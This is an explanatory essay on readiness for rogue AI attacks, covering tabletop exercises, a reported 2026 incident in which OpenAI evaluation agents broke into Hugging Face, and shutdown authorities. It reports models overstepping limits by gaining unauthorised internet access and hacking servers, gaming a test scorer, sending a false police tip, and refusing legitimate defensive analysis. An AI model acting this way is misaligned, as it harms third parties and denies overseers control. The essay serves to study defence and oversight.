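According to the forum essay, defenders have legal sources of money and staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. The essay also argues that the first attempts by rogue AIs might be weak, because an AI whose developer plans to replace it within months may have to act before it is ready or lose its chance. A failed early attempt would warn everyone else. But a patient AI could spend years becoming useful to companies and governments before it acted, and a defender watching for break-ins might see nothing unusual.

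Preparation helps most when there are several layers of defence. If four independent layers each stop 70% of attacks, only 0.8% get through all four (0.3⁴). The essay warns that layering fails if the attacker can win outright in a single field, such as biological weapons. This is true almost by definition, though the essay calls it a theorem, and the real disagreement is over whether any such field exists. Repeated attacks are a more ordinary danger. An attacker that can try 100 times against those four layers has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once, so defenders need to notice failed attempts and respond before one succeeds.

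These advantages would help little if the defenders' own AI turned against them or secretly helped the attacker. Most of the world's computing power is also already used for other work, and its owners would have to agree to lend it. Byrnes's argument therefore seems strongest for an attack that grows within days and weakest for one that needs months to gather resources. The essay concludes that the balance is uncertain.

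### Cabinet exercises

RAND, an American research institute, has tried to find out how officials would respond to a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which rogue AI agents launch a worldwide cyberattack. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on security. They had to work out what the attack meant, discuss the options and recommend a response.

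Players who blamed China wanted a very different response from those who blamed terrorists or a rogue AI. The two responses were incompatible, so a government that chose one and later changed its mind could not simply add the other. Threatening Beijing, for example, might ruin the chance of getting Chinese companies to shut down infected servers.

Many players thought that existing capabilities would not be enough. They said that if the attacker really was a rogue AI, it had already spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible. They wanted faster AI and cyber analysis, tougher infrastructure and a detailed plan written beforehand.

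A second set of exercises, for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, simulated a crisis caused by human criminals. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports that 15 to 20 officials in each country played cabinet ministers. In the first round, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so the ministers could no longer solve the problem by pressuring one company.

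The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis and spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They did not know how exposed their own infrastructure was, so they could not decide what to protect first. They had to rely on the model's developer for information about its risks. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

The ministers had another reason to hesitate, one that better procedures would not remove. Their government had publicly supported and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against it meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. Seagate's managers had a similar reason to protect their existing drives.

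Exercises like these are good at revealing missing contacts, legal powers and lists of vulnerable systems. They cannot show how likely an attack is or whether a response would work, because the organizers decide what the AI can do and how far it has spread. When players call a response nearly impossible, their judgment partly reflects those choices. Exercises also make detection too easy, since the players expect a crisis. Officials may also fail to fix the gaps an exercise reveals. Louisiana officials learned from the Hurricane Pam exercise that they needed buses, but a year later they still hadn't arranged enough.

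### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing several models as agents on ExploitGym, a set of very difficult hacking exercises. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but they got it and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the source for most of the dates below, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is the source for the decision of 27 June.

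| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the affected service, and agents regain internet access |
| 11 July | Agents start running their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
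| 13 July | The attack on Hugging Face ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the evaluations |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face stopped the attack quickly, in about two days over a weekend. But by Willison's count in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the agents needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator access to several of its clusters, or groups of linked servers. That left the clusters exposed for roughly a day to a day and a half. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

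OpenAI was much slower. It decided to stop the evaluations seven or eight weeks after the first sightings and 22 days after the June alert. Authorization doesn't seem to have been the problem, because the on-call staff considered stopping the evaluation in June and decided they didn't need to. Like the European officials, though on a smaller scale, they had an alert but no clear rule for judging how serious it was. The leaders who handled the July incident also did not know the significance of what colleagues had seen in May, much as air traffic managers on September 11 did not know what other centres knew.

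In early July, OpenAI took about three days to rebuild the service, and agents were back on the internet the same day. A defender that takes three days to respond to agents that adapt in a few hours will always be behind unless it stops the agents themselves. OpenAI could have stopped them at any time because they were running on its own evaluation systems. A defender facing a rogue AI on stolen computers would not have such a simple option.

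The attacker was identified a week after the attack ended. Hugging Face did not know whose model was behind the attack when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Willison dates the contact a day earlier. He adds that on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that it had already done so, and only then realized that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

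RAND's players would have had to choose a response during that week, without knowing whether to blame a foreign government, criminals or an AI. They might also have had to wait longer to find out. In this case the developer found its own mistake and reported it within a day or two, which neither a hostile state nor an AI with no owner would do.

The first public notice came three days after the attack ended, and Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, thinks the cautious first notice was right given what the company knew. Waiting for the full account would have delayed the warning to other possible victims by 11 days.

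METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that examined the incident at OpenAI's request, told Forlini that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The agents were not trying to take power. OpenAI found that some had started to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the agents as a group, but neither investigation describes a plan that went beyond the tests. The models were also running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products.

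These dates are therefore a rough guide at best. An AI trying to survive would probably be harder to stop than one trying to pass a test, and it would have good reasons to attract less attention. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the about 17,600 actions the agents took in the attack failed. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. In its own cases, Anthropic found that the models kept to their assigned exercises and sometimes tried to stop.

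### Thirty minutes to explain an alert

OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the evaluation continued when nobody had shown whether it was safe or dangerous, but under the new rule it would be paused. This is a sensible use of pre-delegated authority, since a mistaken pause wastes only some time and computing power.

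OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, which would have been plenty of time with a 30-minute limit. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident and then applied it to the same incident. A new kind of misbehaviour might not trigger an alert, and the 30-minute limit only takes effect once there is one.

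OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to shut systems down without waiting for a person. A half-hour response is quick for a company, but the agents gained administrator access at Hugging Face within half a day, and a faster attack could do a lot of harm in 30 minutes.

### Eighty-one days to report a false tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, falsely indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

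Anthropic took more than two months to discover that its AI had sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip, according to *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026). It told the police on 7 October, according to *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (CBS News, 2026). That was 81 days after the tip. Anthropic cannot have discovered the tip before 18 September, so detection took at least 62 of those days, leaving at most 19 between discovery and notification. Anthropic published its report two days after telling the police. It also briefed the White House on the cases that involved government agencies, and notified each agency.

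The police never received the tip, because it was marked as spam in the website's records and nobody forwarded it. An ordinary precaution against human pranksters had dealt with the problem before anyone knew an AI was involved. Such precautions are easy to overlook in discussions of rogue AI, but their great advantage is that they require no new decision.

Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This remedy is thorough and quick to apply, but it came nearly three months after the tip. Anthropic attributes most of the incidents it disclosed to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not finish a task. As with the attack on Hugging Face, this behavior looks more like overeager work than rebellion. A form on a police website is also far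 less serious than a break-in, so the delay is better evidence of how closely Anthropic was checking its tests than of how it would respond to an emergency.

### Slow adoption and rushed adoption

Hugging Face used AI to detect the attack and then to analyse it. It first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, according to Forlini, but they refused much of the work. Their safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying malicious commands from an attacker writing them. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

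A federal agency could hardly have made that switch during an attack. It would have needed an authorization to operate, which usually takes months, and using a Chinese model would have raised further questions. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident. For an agency, this would mean completing the paperwork for a model it may never need, then repeating some of that work as better models appear.

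Vaintrob (2025) argues in *The AI Adoption Gap*, a paper from the research group Forethought, that the US government faces risks if it adopts AI too slowly or too hastily. If it falls too far behind, it may not understand what AI companies and their systems are doing, or be able to respond to a threat. But if it hurries, somebody could use its AI systems to steal data or influence decisions. The systems might also fail badly or escape control.

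The two dangers are connected, because an agency that puts off adopting AI is more likely to adopt it in a panic. After a conspicuous failure, officials would face pressure to automate quickly, with no experienced staff and little time to test the systems. American regulators made a similar mistake when they let companies sell COVID-19 antibody tests without authorization.

A constant delay also leaves an agency's models further behind when AI improves faster. Suppose an agency's models are always seven months behind the best ones. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every seven months, the agency's models can handle tasks half as long as the best models can. If it doubles every three and a half months, they can handle tasks only a quarter as long.

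Some of Vaintrob's evidence is out of date. In early 2025 she found that private job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI. Since then the Pentagon has opened its GenAI.mil portal. But she also expected civilian agencies to lag most, and CISA's wait for Mythos fits that forecast.

She recommends that agencies hire technical staff, tidy up their data and reuse one another's approvals. She also suggests preparing emergency teams of AI experts who could join the government at short notice, and choosing a few light safeguards that agencies would keep in a crisis, because they will drop burdensome ones when they are short of time. That last point seems right, and it gives even people who care mostly about safety a reason to avoid very long checklists. Agencies would also have to arrange the emergency teams' security clearances and accounts in advance.

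### Plans for a loss of control

Researchers use the term "loss of control" for situations in which people can no longer adequately restrain an autonomous AI system. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025) found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It also found that governments and companies had no shared definition or list of warning signs. The report recommended agreed criteria, regular drills, protection for whistleblowers and better tracking of large computing resources. It warned that containment might fail if an AI gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

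Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, tried to supply better definitions in its Loss of Control Playbook later that year. The playbook grades incidents by severity and duration, from a deviation to a permanent loss of control. This scale might have reduced arguments among officials in the European exercises, but it would be less useful in the first hours of an attack, when nobody knows how long it will last. The playbook's more practical advice is to limit in advance where companies deploy a system, what tools it has and what it may do without permission.

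In November 2025, Michael Vermeer of RAND looked at the other extreme, reviewing what governments could do about a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. His options included shutting down the global internet, releasing other AI programs to hunt the rogue one, and detonating nuclear weapons at high altitude to destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. He doubted they would work well. They would also do severe damage, since hospitals, water systems and the defenders themselves depend on the same networks. A government would want to be very sure before using them, which would give the AI more time to spread. A hunting program would also raise Byrnes's problem of trust again, because people would have to release one powerful AI to stop another.

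### Who can switch off a data centre

The obvious step between pausing a test and ordering a global shutdown is to turn off the computers the AI is using. Several people could order this under existing rules, most of which legislators wrote for other purposes.

| Who | What they could stop | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's developer | Copies on its own machines | It can't reach stolen copies |
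| A cloud company | One customer's machines, under its contract | It has to notice, or believe a complaint |
| A court | Machines covered by a warrant or order | It needs evidence and usually has no power abroad |
| The European Commission | The supply of a general-purpose model in the EU | It acts against a provider, and a rogue AI may have none |
| The US president | "Wire communication" facilities, under a 1934 law | He must first proclaim a war or a threat of war |

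No American law appears to name an official who can close a data centre because a rogue AI is running there. It is unclear whether the Communications Act of 1934 covers data centres or whether a rogue AI would count as a threat of war, and lawyers would have to argue both questions during the attack.

Courts can be quick when prosecutors are ready. In 2021 a judge let the FBI delete hackers' back doors from hundreds of private email servers in the United States without asking the owners first. But the approval came more than five weeks after Microsoft released patches for the flaws involved. The FBI had given owners time to clean up their servers, which was reasonable for back doors that did not spread by themselves.

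Governments can also pressure a cooperative company, as the White House did before Anthropic shut down Fable worldwide, but this works only when there is a company to contact.

The cloud company and the developer are likely to act first. They can see the machines, they have engineers on duty, and their contracts usually let them suspend a customer who attacks other people. Hugging Face and OpenAI ended the attack of July 2026 themselves, and there is no sign that any official ordered them to. The government might therefore help most by quickly telling these companies what to look for and promising not to punish them for honest mistakes. Without that promise, a company that has been sued for accidentally disconnecting a hospital may hesitate to act on the next warning.

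Turning off one customer's machines is much safer than closing the whole building, because the other customers can keep working. Officials who can only close the whole building will hesitate to do so.

Even a fast shutdown fails if it misses one copy. Suppose a rogue AI is running in ten data centres and defenders have a 90% chance of stopping it at each one before it can move. If those chances are independent, defenders stop all ten copies only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Raising the chance at each site to 99% raises the chance of stopping all ten to 90%. The outcome depends most on the slowest site, which may be in a country where officials are still debating whether there is a crisis.
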